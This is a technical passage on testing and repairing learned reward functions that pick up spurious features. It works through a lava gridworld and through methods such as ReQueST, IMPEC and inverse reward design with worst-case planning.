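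Averaging works here because the false rewards in uncovered cells are largely random. If five networks err independently, averaging them reduces the typical error by a factor of √5, about 2.2. The baselines in the trap experiment also averaged several networks but still failed. All four had learned from the same labels, none of which were likely to mark the trap, so there was no reason for their errors to cancel.

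The labels in the fragility study came from a program, the true rewards were simple, and the effect of extra sampler training was not clear in the gridworld. A new policy trained on a learned reward can also do better than the policy trained alongside it. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) trains new policies on frozen rewards in an Arctic shipping task. With one method, the policy trained alongside the reward scored only 4.2%, although the same reward could be used to train a new policy that worked. How well a method predicted the data also did not indicate how well its reward would work for retraining. The method that gave the data the highest likelihood had a retraining score of 0.35 ± 0.24, while a method with a lower likelihood scored 0.81 ± 0.06.

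To test whether a learned reward is safe from new start states, a tester therefore needs to take two separate steps, freezing the reward and moving the start. Reddy and colleagues did both when they let the agent plan again from the far corner. McKinney and colleagues froze the reward but did not move the start.

### Other causes of the same failure

Even if a retrained agent enters a hazard, the learned reward doesn't necessarily rely on a spurious feature. The optimiser may have failed, or the task may be impossible from that start state. A basic control is to train another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm and start states. If that agent also enters the hazard, the learned reward may not be the cause.

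If only the agent with the learned reward fails, the tester can compare the two agents' returns under that reward, as Tien and colleagues did, to check whether the failure scores higher. The comparison does not show the cause, and at least three explanations besides a spurious feature are possible.

A learned reward can be wrong because the learning algorithm models chance incorrectly. In the RiskyPath task of Freire and colleagues, the agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route in two moves, or gamble on a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a state worth −100, for an average of −49.5. Maximum entropy IRL, an older form of inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a demonstrator can choose among whole runs, including lucky ones, so it can wrongly infer a reward that favours the gamble from the expert's behaviour. It did poorly on the task, while a later version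 that handles chance correctly did well. A tester can check for the problem by repeating the experiment with deterministic moves.

A second explanation is a bias that arises because many programs give the end of an episode a value of zero. If the learned reward is negative everywhere else, the agent gains by ending the episode early, and if it is positive, the agent gains by carrying on. Freire and colleagues tested this with two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. They ran three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that learns a reward by training a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Two implementations matched the expert when long episodes were better and did worse than random when short ones were better, while the third did the opposite.

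In the corridor, this bias can produce exactly the same failures as the glow. Suppose the learned rewards for the goal and the lava are both correct, but the learned reward for each move is −4 instead of −1. From cell 8, the learned return is 10 − 32 = −22 at the goal and −10 − 8 = −18 at the lava, so the agent enters the lava. From cell 7, the goal is better, at −18 against −22. The agent enters the lava only from cells 8 and 9, as it does with the glow, so testing every start cell would not show which fault the agent has. Checking the learned reward for lava would, because it is −10 with this bias and +5 with the glow.

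The third explanation is a wrong assumption about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in a gridworld with lava. A simulated person considers only demonstrations that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests the place to finish. The best of these crosses some lava. Another path avoids the lava but doesn't end at the goal. The robot wrongly assumes that the person considered and rejected this path, so it infers the wrong reward. On a map where the goal is worth 2, acting on that reward led to a regret of 0.666 compared with acting on what the robot would have inferred from the correct set of choices.

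Here the demonstrations do cover the lava, so collecting more of the same kind would not help. In randomised tests on four other maps, Freedman and colleagues found that the median regret was zero for every type of wrong assumption they studied, so most mistakes of this kind did not change the robot's behaviour. Mean regret was much higher for one type, where the choices the person had only partly overlap with those the robot assumes, and the best option is one the person never had. In the worst cases, the robot infers the opposite of the truth. A tester can check for this fault by repeating the inference with a corrected set of choices and rerunning the robot from the same start states.

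### A test protocol

These experiments suggest the following procedure for a gridworld, where the tester knows the true reward and the position of every hazard:

1. Freeze the learned reward. Plan one policy on it and another on the true reward, using the same algorithm for both. On a small map, exact planning gives the best action in every cell, so one calculation covers all the starts.
2. Work out the number of steps from each open cell to the nearest hazard and divide the cells into bands. If the map is too large to try every cell, take starts from every band and the most from the nearest one.
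3. Report the average over all cells and the result from the worst start separately.
4. Count the runs that enter a hazard, and report that number beside the return.
5. Repeat the whole process with rewards learned from new data and new random seeds.

The bands make the search for failures more efficient. On a 50 × 50 map with 2,500 open cells, ten of which lead the agent into a hazard, a hundred uniformly random starts would miss all ten 67% of the time. If the ten cells all lie in a band of 60 near the hazard, twenty random starts from that band would miss them only about 3% of the time. Because the tester has chosen more starts near hazards, the raw failure rate will be higher than the rate for the whole map. To correct for this, the tester has to weight each band's failure rate by the number of cells in it.

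Tests should also include starts outside the band nearest the hazard. In the trap experiment, the hazard lay on the way to the goal, so an agent could have started far from it and still crossed it. A tester who doesn't know what the hazards are can't choose starts by distance from them, but starts unlike anything in the training data are a reasonable substitute.

Evaluations should count hazard entries separately from regret, because an agent can incur more regret by wasting time, as the agent that pushed against a wall did, than by entering lava. Mean regret may therefore fall after a change to the reward that stops an agent freezing in some cells but sends it into lava from others.

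When moves are deterministic and the tester has tried every cell, the result is exact for that map and policy. Otherwise, the policy may still enter a hazard even if it never did so in testing. If the true rate of hazard entry is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without an entry, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. After a hundred such runs, the rate could still be almost 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand at the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs.

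The bound applies only to the distribution of starts that the runs came from. Three thousand clean runs from cells 1 to 7 provide no information about cell 8. It also applies to one policy, and repeated runs with the same reward reveal little about how often the learning method produces bad rewards. For that, each independently learned reward counts as a single trial. If three learned rewards all pass, the method could still produce a bad one as often as 63% of the time at the same level of confidence. With 15, the limit is 18%. (The 3/n rule is too rough for such small numbers, so these figures come from the exact formula.)

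Changing only the start also makes a failure easier to attribute. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up a gridworld for this purpose. In one condition, the agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom, while the target and the obstacles stay where they were. Other conditions change how the obstacles move, what the rewards are or what the agent sees. The programmer supplies the rewards, including −10 for an obstacle. The framework therefore compares how learning algorithms perform when conditions change and does not test a learned reward, though the same set-up would work for testing one.

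### Faults that no start will reveal

A learned reward can be wrong even if the agent behaves safely from every start cell. For example, a missing lava penalty does no harm from any start in the corridor, and only a different map would expose it.

The test map also has to contain the hazard. If the tester's corridor had ordinary floor instead of lava, the agent would pass from every start, even though the learned reward for lava would still be +5. *GIFT* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots that learn from demonstrations with particular objects. When the robot encounters a new object, the learned reward may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states containing it.

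Some correlations hold everywhere on a map, so changing the agent's start state does not break them. In Michaud and colleagues' gridworld, for example, the goal block is visible only until the agent reaches it. Breaking this correlation would require changing the map, such as by removing the block.

Changes in how the world responds to actions need a separate test. *MAVRL* (2026) keeps learned rewards fixed in gridworlds with cliffs and traps and raises the probability that the agent's move is random from 0 to 0.8. This can show whether a reward still produces good behaviour when one slip might do serious harm, which is hard to learn by changing only the start state. At 0.8, every action in these gridworlds is equally likely whatever the agent intends, so all the methods get the same score and the test can no longer distinguish a good reward from a bad one.

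Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build such changes into the learning stage by collecting expert demonstrations under several dynamics. To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, their algorithm chooses the dynamics that should most reduce its uncertainty about the expert's reward. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics. Such a reward should hold up when the floor becomes slippery, but it offers no obvious protection against a type of terrain absent from the demonstrations.

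## Collecting data that breaks the correlation

An engineer can repair a learned reward by adding data in which the spurious feature and the true one come apart. In the glowing corridor, with the goal at cell 0 and lava at cell 10, one label is enough. People have labelled the goal +10 and the floor 0, so the smallest fit gives a weight of 5 to the goal feature and 5 to glow, and the lava gets +5. Suppose somebody now labels the lava −10. If the glow weight is w, the goal label requires a goal weight of 10 − w, and the lava label requires a lava weight of −10 − w. The sum of squares is

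$$(10-w)^2 + (-10-w)^2 + w^2 = 200 + 3w^2$$

which is smallest at w = 0. The fit is then 10 for goal, −10 for lava and 0 for glow, which are the correct weights.

### What one label can do

Each label fixes the weighted sum for one combination of features. More goal labels only repeat a combination already in the data, which is presumably why ten times as many comparisons barely helped in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the smallest exact fit after different additions to the original labels.

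| Added labels | Goal weight | Lava weight | Glow weight | Learned reward for lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 100 more goal labels | 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| One glowing floor cell, labelled 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One lava cell, labelled −10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The glowing floor cell breaks the correlation completely, but it only removes the attraction to lava. The learned reward still has no penalty for lava, so on an open map the agent would take a shortcut across it. To teach the reward model the penalty, the engineer needs data about the lava itself.

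The lava label recovers the exact weights partly by luck, because the rewards of +10 and −10 cancel out. If the true penalty were −50, the smallest fit would have a glow weight of −13.3. The goal and the lava would still get the right rewards, since both have labels, but a harmless glowing lamp would get a reward of −13.3.

It is seldom obvious which label to request, and the original model's errors don't help because it fits every label perfectly. One solution is to train several copies of the model from different random starting weights. Their predictions match wherever the labels determine the reward, and keep some of their initial differences elsewhere. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 and the copies are trained by gradient descent without a penalty, their predictions for the goal are identical, but their predictions for lava vary around +5 with a standard deviation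 of about 1.2. Nearly every copy predicts a positive reward for lava, but the spread in their predictions shows that a label for lava would be useful.

The learner could also query the places with the highest predicted rewards first. It would then query the lava second, after the goal. Either way, it has to be able to query cell 10 without sending the agent there.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

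*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* presents ReQueST, an algorithm for collecting data that breaks the correlation. In the previous section's trap task, ReQueST trained the agent that stayed out of the trap.

ReQueST starts by exploring the environment with random policies, without a user. From these runs it learns a generative model, which estimates how likely any run τ is:

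$$p_\phi(\tau) \propto p_\phi(s_0)\prod_{t} p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the start state, and the others come from a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. With camera images, ReQueST also learns to compress each image into a few numbers, so it can search over these numbers instead of pixels.

It then composes four imaginary runs, each to maximise a different objective. The uncertainty objective looks for disagreement among the m networks that make up the reward model:

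$$J_u(\tau) = \operatorname{mean}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_{i,t}\,\|\,\bar q_t\right)\right]$$

Here $q_{i,t}$ is the probabilities that network $i$ gives to the three possible labels at step $t$, and $\bar q_t$ is their average over the networks. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, so the objective is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities at every step.

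The objectives for high and low predicted reward are

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau}\hat r(s,a,s'), \qquad J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$$

Maximising J₊ produces behaviour with high predicted reward, so that the user can point out where the reward model is wrong. Maximising J₋ produces behaviour with very low predicted reward, which adds unsafe examples to data that usually contains few of them.

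The novelty objective is the average distance from the runs that the user has already labelled, which form the set 𝒟:

$$J_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal D} d(\tau,\tau')$$

The distance d is larger when the states in the two runs are less alike.

An unrestricted search might produce runs that make no sense to a person. ReQueST therefore adds a realism term and chooses

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \bigl[J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)\bigr]$$

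A large λ keeps the imaginary run close to runs that are likely under the generative model, and λ = 0 removes this restriction. The user labels every step of the four runs, and the networks are retrained on the enlarged data. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with how the model scores good and bad behaviour. The agent then plans with the finished reward and the dynamics model.

In the trap task, the first high-reward queries appeared in the upper right corner, where the reward model had wrongly extrapolated from the demonstrations. The simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal and the low-reward queries inside the trap. The uncertain queries lay along the edges of the goal and the trap, where labels would show the exact shape of each region.

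The final reward model correctly classified every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never fell into the trap. Learning the reward involved no real runs apart from the initial demonstrations, which came from the safe side of the map.

The result depends on a favourable set-up. Each query was a single jump from the start to any position in the square, with λ = 0, which let ReQueST query positions in the trap directly. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the dynamics model by hand, so the experiment needed no exploration, which is the part of the method most likely to put a real agent in danger.

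They point out that one generative model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the harm from any accidents during exploration across those tasks. They also suggest training it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures. Safe demonstrations alone may not be enough, because a model trained without examples of lava has no obvious way to generate it. In another of their tests, the labelled examples were handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and the test digits were 0 to 4, but the generative model had trained on images of all ten.

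The best objectives varied between tasks. In the trap task, only removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance. In a car-racing game with camera images, the low-reward queries mattered most because they supplied examples of driving off the road. Strictly realistic queries worked best in the racing game, but the trap task was designed to make them fail.

### Choosing among recorded runs

Engineers often cannot generate new behaviour and have only recorded runs. IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), a method by Chen and colleagues, selects which of these runs to ask about and gets more than one label from each answer.

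IMPEC begins with comparisons between random pairs of runs and fits a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. It then picks one run at a time and inserts it into a chain ordered from best to worst. A person compares the new run with a few runs already in the chain to find its position, and the network's estimate narrows the search. Runs that the person considers equally good share a place.

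Once a run has a position in the chain, IMPEC can infer how it compares with every other run there. If A is better than B and B is better than C, nobody has to compare A with C. A full chain holds 30 runs, which gives 435 ordered pairs if there are no ties. An ideal sorting procedure would need only about 108 comparisons.

To choose the next run ξ, IMPEC calculates its information gain, which measures how much knowing the run's position ψ in the chain T would reduce uncertainty about the network's weights θ:

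$$I(\theta;\psi\mid T,\xi) = H(\theta\mid T,\xi) - H(\theta\mid\psi,T,\xi)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In practice, IMPEC draws ten sets of weights and measures how much their predictions of the run's rank differ. Suppose one set rewards still water and another rewards reaching the goal. A run that stops halfway to the goal would rank near the top under the first and near the bottom under the second, so its true rank rules one out. If both sets gave the same probabilities for the run's rank, the information gain would be zero, however spread out those probabilities were.

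Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with the standard method and with two others that also choose their questions but consider only one pair at a time. They limited each method to 300 questions on Lava and 600 on Lava-Position. The table gives the true return over five seeds.

| Task | Standard | Pairwise information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 9.75 ± 9.39 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |
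| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 4.66 ± 2.53 | 7.21 ± 2.20 |

The p-values comparing IMPEC with the standard method were 0.08 on Lava, 0.01 on Lava-Position, 0.10 on Empty and 0.09 on Dynamic Obstacles. They were higher on Fetch (0.26) and Go to Door (0.37), where every method did badly. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as "not particularly strong". With six tasks, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value of about 0.008, so even the Lava-Position result might not meet that threshold.

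In the experiment with 25 seeds, the standard method failed six times and IMPEC failed twice (p = 0.082). IMPEC failed three times without the derived comparisons, four times with randomly chosen runs, and six times without the ranking, the same as the standard method. This suggests that ranking contributes to the improvement, but a difference of four runs is weak evidence of how much.

The standard method can catch up to IMPEC if it has more data. It still failed sometimes with 900 comparisons and needed 1,500 before its results varied as little as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues count this as ten times the data because IMPEC started with 150 random pairs. But IMPEC also used 150 answers from people while sorting, so the standard method needed five times as many answers in total.

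Deriving comparisons can multiply people's mistakes, because one wrong answer can misplace a run and reverse its order relative to many others. Chen and colleagues kept label noise fairly low and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation. Their method is also limited to recorded runs, so if the water were still only at the goal in all of them, any ranking would be consistent with both explanations.

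### Looking for what different experts share

Sometimes the existing data contain the necessary variation, but pooling hides it. Ovinnikov and colleagues keep each expert's demonstrations separate. They assume that the experts are all nearly optimal and differ only in personal preferences, so a feature that matters for the task should explain all the experts' behaviour in the same way.

They add an invariance penalty to inverse reinforcement learning. In the version for small environments, the penalty for expert e is

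$$\bigl\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\varphi(\xi)] \bigr\rVert^2$$

The first term is the average of the features φ over this expert's runs. The second is the average of the same features over the runs that the learned reward predicts. A neural network computes the features and is trained to reduce the penalty for all the experts together.

Suppose one of the couriers from earlier passes the bakery on 90% of deliveries and another on 10%. A single reward predicts one rate q for both. No choice of q brings the sum of the two penalties, (0.9 − q)² + (0.1 − q)², below 0.32, so training can reduce it further only by giving the bakery less weight. Reaching the customer creates no such conflict, because both couriers always do it. But if both couriers also passed the bakery on every delivery, the penalty would not lower the bakery's weight. Similarly, data from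 ten experts in the corridor would not help if all ten went to the glowing goal and none went near the lava.

In a gridworld, Ovinnikov and colleagues gave the algorithm three groups of demonstrations, each following a different path from the bottom left corner to the top right. They compared maps of the learned rewards and judged that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning mostly reproduced the recorded paths, while the version with the penalty produced a reward that took the different paths into account.

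Their numerical test used simulated walking robots. The experts were trained policies with random noise added to some of their actions. After learning a reward, the researchers froze it, changed the robot's body mass and trained a new policy. These are the mean true returns for one of their three learning algorithms, over five seeds:

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
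|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

On every robot, the invariance penalty gave better results than using no penalty. But a smoothness penalty did almost as well on HalfCheetah and slightly better on Hopper. The smoothness penalty only keeps the learned reward from changing too abruptly and doesn't depend on which expert supplied the data, so the improvement on those two robots may have little to do with removing spurious features.

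Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot by comparing results. They call the lack of an automatic way to set it the method's main limitation. Someone without access to the true reward would find it hard to make that choice.

### Changing the environment

An agent can also produce the missing counterexamples itself. Volodin and colleagues reward an agent for disproving a model of its environment. A programmer supplies a list of high-level features, such as the number of keys the agent holds. A linear model then learns to predict each feature from the features one step earlier. The method assumes that a correct model will hold however the agent behaves, so it looks for the model G that does best under the policy π that is worst for it:

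$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G)$$

$L_\pi(G)$ is the model's prediction error on data from policy π. In practice, the researchers alternate between training an agent to expose errors and refitting the model on the larger data set.

They tried three ways to reward the agent. The Loss method rewards it for reaching states that the model predicts badly. The Edge method picks one link, such as "keys increase health", and rewards the agent for reaching states where the supposed cause is high and the supposed effect is low. The Node method rewards it for setting one feature to a chosen value while changing little else.

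In the gridworld, the agent eats food to stay alive and collects keys to open chests. On two of the maps, it usually picks up a key before it eats. The display sometimes shows food that isn't there. A model can therefore predict health better by combining the food display with the presence of a key, although keys have no effect on health. To break the correlation, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

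Data from a random policy, or from one trained to earn the environment's reward, almost never led to the correct model on these two maps. Data from the trained interventions led to it more often. The Loss method worked best on the smaller map, because the other methods waste time when they pick the wrong link or feature to test. On a third map with a new random layout each time, even data from random behaviour was enough to learn the correct model.

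The experiment concerned the causes of events in the environment, not a reward learned from people. In the glowing corridor, the Loss method would find the mistake at once, because the model predicts +5 for lava where the true reward is −10, a squared error of 225, and makes no error anywhere else. But the agent would have to walk into the lava to measure this error, so the method suits a simulator better than a real machine.

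A person can change the environment more safely. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) consider a robot arm that should not pass over a laptop. Normally, a person would correct the robot by dragging the arm away. If a cup stands next to the laptop, this moves the arm away from both and does not show which object matters. In their alternative, the person leaves the robot's motion fixed and moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable.

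Difference vectors show the advantage. Suppose one feature measures distance to the laptop and another measures distance to the cup. Dragging the arm away changes both by about the same amount, giving a vector close to (1, 1). Moving only the laptop changes just the first feature, giving (1, 0). The method assumes that the person moves only the object that matters and that the reward model's inputs describe that object.

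Ngui and colleagues tested this with the laptop and cup side by side. After corrections to the robot's motion, every model they tried learned to avoid both objects' starting positions. After edits to the scene, a model with hand-designed inputs for the relation between the robot's hand and each object learned to avoid roughly the correct area. Two graph neural networks, which had to learn these relations, avoided too wide an area. An earlier method that took the robot's state and the objects' positions as inputs could not connect the preference with the laptop. The added data therefore helped only when the model could represent the difference.

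The researchers made all the edits themselves and plan a user study of how people choose between correcting a robot and correcting the scene. Ordinary users might move several objects at once, which would bring back some of the ambiguity.

### Using a language model's knowledge

*GIFT* leaves the learned reward unchanged and reinterprets new situations instead. It takes pairs of robot runs, one that a person prefers and one that they do not, described in words and numbers. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) infers a general intention from the contrast, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, the language model decides which training object plays the same role, or labels the new one a distractor. The robot then evaluates each planned run as if it involved the training object:

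$$\tilde r(\xi'\mid\hat\omega) = \hat r\bigl(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\bigr)$$

Here ξ′ is the new run, $\hat\omega$ is the inferred intention and f replaces the new objects with familiar ones.

For example, if the robot learned to pack a paintbrush, the method should treat modelling clay like a paintbrush and ignore a toothbrush, even though the toothbrush is closer in appearance and name. The method relies on the language model's common sense to identify what the person cares about, so it may not need more data from the person.

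The experiments covered four tabletop tasks and more than 50 objects absent from the training scenes. The main measure was how often the adjusted reward picked the preferred run from a pair. The method beat the next-best one by 20% on two packing and storage tasks and by 7% on two simpler tasks. One comparison method used the same language model without first inferring an intention, so the improvement does not come from the language model alone. The method also made fewer matching errors than the alternatives on objects chosen to look or sound misleading.

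The paper also gives a bound on how far replacing objects can move the adjusted reward from the original learned reward for the same run. Since the original reward may be wrong about new objects, a small difference does not show that the adjusted reward is right.

The method is also limited when the robot meets a new hazard, such as lava. GPT-4o can surely recognise that lava is dangerous, but the method only lets it match lava to a training object or label it a distractor. If nothing in the training data carried a penalty, lava could not receive one either. Labelling it a distractor might remove a false attraction, as labelling the glowing floor did in the corridor, but the robot would still have no reason to avoid it. The paper also reports that the inferred intentions can vary unpredictably in how general they are, and that the method cannot yet abstain when uncertain.

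### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies the search for counterexamples to training levels instead of labels. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent has the most regret, and the agent trains on them. The aim is to find the policy with

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\; G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where Λ is a distribution over levels and $G^R$ is average regret under the reward R.

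The paper proves that ordinary training does not guarantee that an agent learns the right goal when informative levels are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy such as "go to the corner". An agent that ignores the true goal in all of those levels loses at most 0.01 of its average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce this agent. However, a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible must also be within 0.01 of the best possible return in deployment, as long as the deployment levels were available to the adversary. In the paper's experiments, current algorithms did not always reach such a policy.

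The method does not require advance knowledge of the proxy, but it assumes that the agent can train on the distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward signal on those levels reliably favours the true goal. The paper acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

With a learned reward, the adversary could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent in the glowing corridor walks safely to the goal from every cell. Under the learned reward, which gives the lava +5, its regret is 1 from cell 8 and 3 from cell 9, because walking into the lava would have earned more. An adversary that relied on this reward would therefore keep starting the agent in cell 9 until the agent learned to walk into the lava.

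## Acting cautiously when the reward is uncertain

New data only help if somebody thinks to collect them. An agent that encounters lava before anyone has labelled it has to rely on the reward it has already learned. But it can also keep track of other rewards that fit the same data and avoid places where the rewards differ.

In the corridor with a glowing goal at cell 0 and lava at cell 10, people have labelled only the goal (+10) and the floor (0). Suppose the agent considers three rewards that fit these labels exactly:

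| Goal weight | Glow weight | Lava weight | Reward for goal | Reward for lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | +10 | +5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |

The average of the three reward functions gives the lava +5, the same as the smallest fit, so an agent that plans on the average enters the lava from cells 8 and 9. A cautious agent could instead give each cell the lowest reward that any of the three assigns to it. The goal's reward stays at +10 and the lava's drops to 0. From cell 9, the agent now expects a return of 1 from walking to the goal and −1 from stepping into the lava, so it walks to the goal, as it does from the other eight starting cells.

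### Which rewards are plausible

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested in Lavaland, systematically finds such candidates. It treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer wants. It assumes only that the written reward tends to produce good behaviour in the training environment the designer had in mind. The value the written reward gives to anything absent from that environment is therefore not evidence of what the designer wants.

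Let w̃ be the weights of the given reward, w* the true weights and M̃ the training environment. The method first predicts how an agent would behave in training under the given reward. It assumes that the agent takes each path ξ with a probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)), where φ(ξ) lists the path's feature totals. The average of φ(ξ) over these paths is φ̃, which summarises the behaviour that the given reward produces. The probability that a designer who wants w* would write w̃ is then

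$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}$$

Here β sets how reliably the designer picks a good reward. The normalising constant Z̃ adds up the same exponential over every reward that the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, which is the probability of each possible true reward given the evidence:

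$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the agent sees the given reward.

For example, in a training corridor with no lava, the designer might choose between a reward that sends the agent to the goal and one that leaves it standing still. If we ignore the cost of moving and set β to 0.5, a designer for whom the goal cell is worth 10 picks the first reward with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%. If the cell is worth 0 to the designer, the probability is 50%, and if it is worth −10, it is 0.7%. The choice is therefore good evidence that the goal cell is worth reaching. But the likelihood is 99.3% for all three rewards in the table and for the correct weights (10 for goal, −10 for lava and 0 for glow), since all four give the goal cell 10 and the corridor contains no lava. The choice therefore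 leaves the relative probabilities of these four rewards as the prior set them.

The normalising constant keeps the method from favouring rewards that are simply high for every path. It is hard to compute, because it covers all the rewards that the designer might have written and each one requires the agent to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples N rewards, plans for each and adds up the results:

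$$\hat Z(w)=\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_w)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_i)$$

The features φᵢ come from the behaviour that optimises the i-th sampled reward, and φ_w from the behaviour that optimises w. They found including w in the sum helped.

The other approximation integrates over paths instead of rewards:

$$Z(w)=\left(\int\exp(w\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This reduces the problem to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The agent infers the reward as if it had watched β demonstrations with average features φ̃, so a more reliable designer has the same effect as more demonstrations.

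### Planning for the worst case

The agent draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and has to choose one path. If it maximises the average reward over the samples, it gets the same path as if it had only the average weights, and its uncertainty has no effect. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines rewards written separately for several environments, plans in this way for simplicity and acknowledges that it disregards uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning instead. In one version, the agent judges each whole path by the sampled reward that rates it lowest:

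$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

In the other, it takes the lowest reward separately at every step:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s)$$

The corridor calculation used the step-by-step version, but the whole-path version gives the same answer there because a run enters at most one cell on which the rewards disagree. The two versions differ on a path that crosses a red patch and a blue patch if one sampled reward gives the patches −4 and +4 and another gives them +4 and −4. The whole-path version scores this path 0, while the step-by-step version counts −4 for each patch and scores it −8, a total that neither reward would give.

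The stepwise version is more pessimistic, but it needs fewer samples. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and each sampled reward penalises each kind with an independent probability of one half. With ten samples, there is a 74% chance that at least one reward penalises all three kinds, but a 99.7% chance that every kind has at least one reward that penalises it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their finding that the stepwise version was substantially more robust.

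In Lavaland, agents that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than the literal agent in both the side-effect and the two-sensor conditions. In the two-sensor condition, shifting reward weight from one sensor to the other makes no difference in training, so the posterior includes rewards based on either sensor. The cautious agent therefore heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

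The method also worked in the harder version with a reward fitted by regression. No feature marked the lava, but many weightings of the 50 numbers in each cell fit the familiar terrain equally well while giving different rewards for lava, so the lowest estimate of lava's reward is poor.

The classifier version was much harder for every method, including this one. In that version, the designer's reward depends on the classifier's labels, while the agent looks for a linear reward on the raw numbers. The agent has to find weights that reproduce behaviour based on the labels and work out how uncertain those weights are.

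These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first compared several planners on the two conditions with indicators, then used the best one in the main experiment. An engineer who doesn't know where the lava is could not choose a planner this way.

### Good surprises and questions for the designer

A cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold. Suppose cell 10 of the corridor is a harmless glowing cell worth +8. The three candidate rewards give it 0, +5 and +10, as they gave the lava, so the cautious agent scores it 0. From cell 9, the agent walks nine steps to the goal for a return of 1, although one step to the glowing cell would have given a return of 7.

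Starting from cell 9, worst-case planning loses 6 points if the unfamiliar cell is good, while averaging loses 12 points if it is lava. Worst-case planning therefore scores higher on average only if the chance of lava is above one third. With a true lava penalty of −100, that threshold falls to about 6%. Worst-case planning makes most sense where mistakes are very harmful or most unfamiliar things are bad.

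The agent could also ask the designer follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be the key to dealing with wrong rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. The agent offers the designer a set of possible rewards, asks which produces the best behaviour in the training environment, and updates the posterior after each answer.

In the corridor, this would not help with the lava, because all three candidates send the agent to the goal when there is no lava, and the designer has no reason to prefer one. The question has to be about an environment that contains the new object.

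Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, collects the environments that the agent encounters during deployment and asks the designer about them in batches. The designer sees the same set of rewards for every environment in a batch but answers separately for each one. Between batches, the agent plans cautiously under the current posterior. Liampas tested this in 12 × 12 gridworlds, where a program that had access to the true reward answered in place of the designer.

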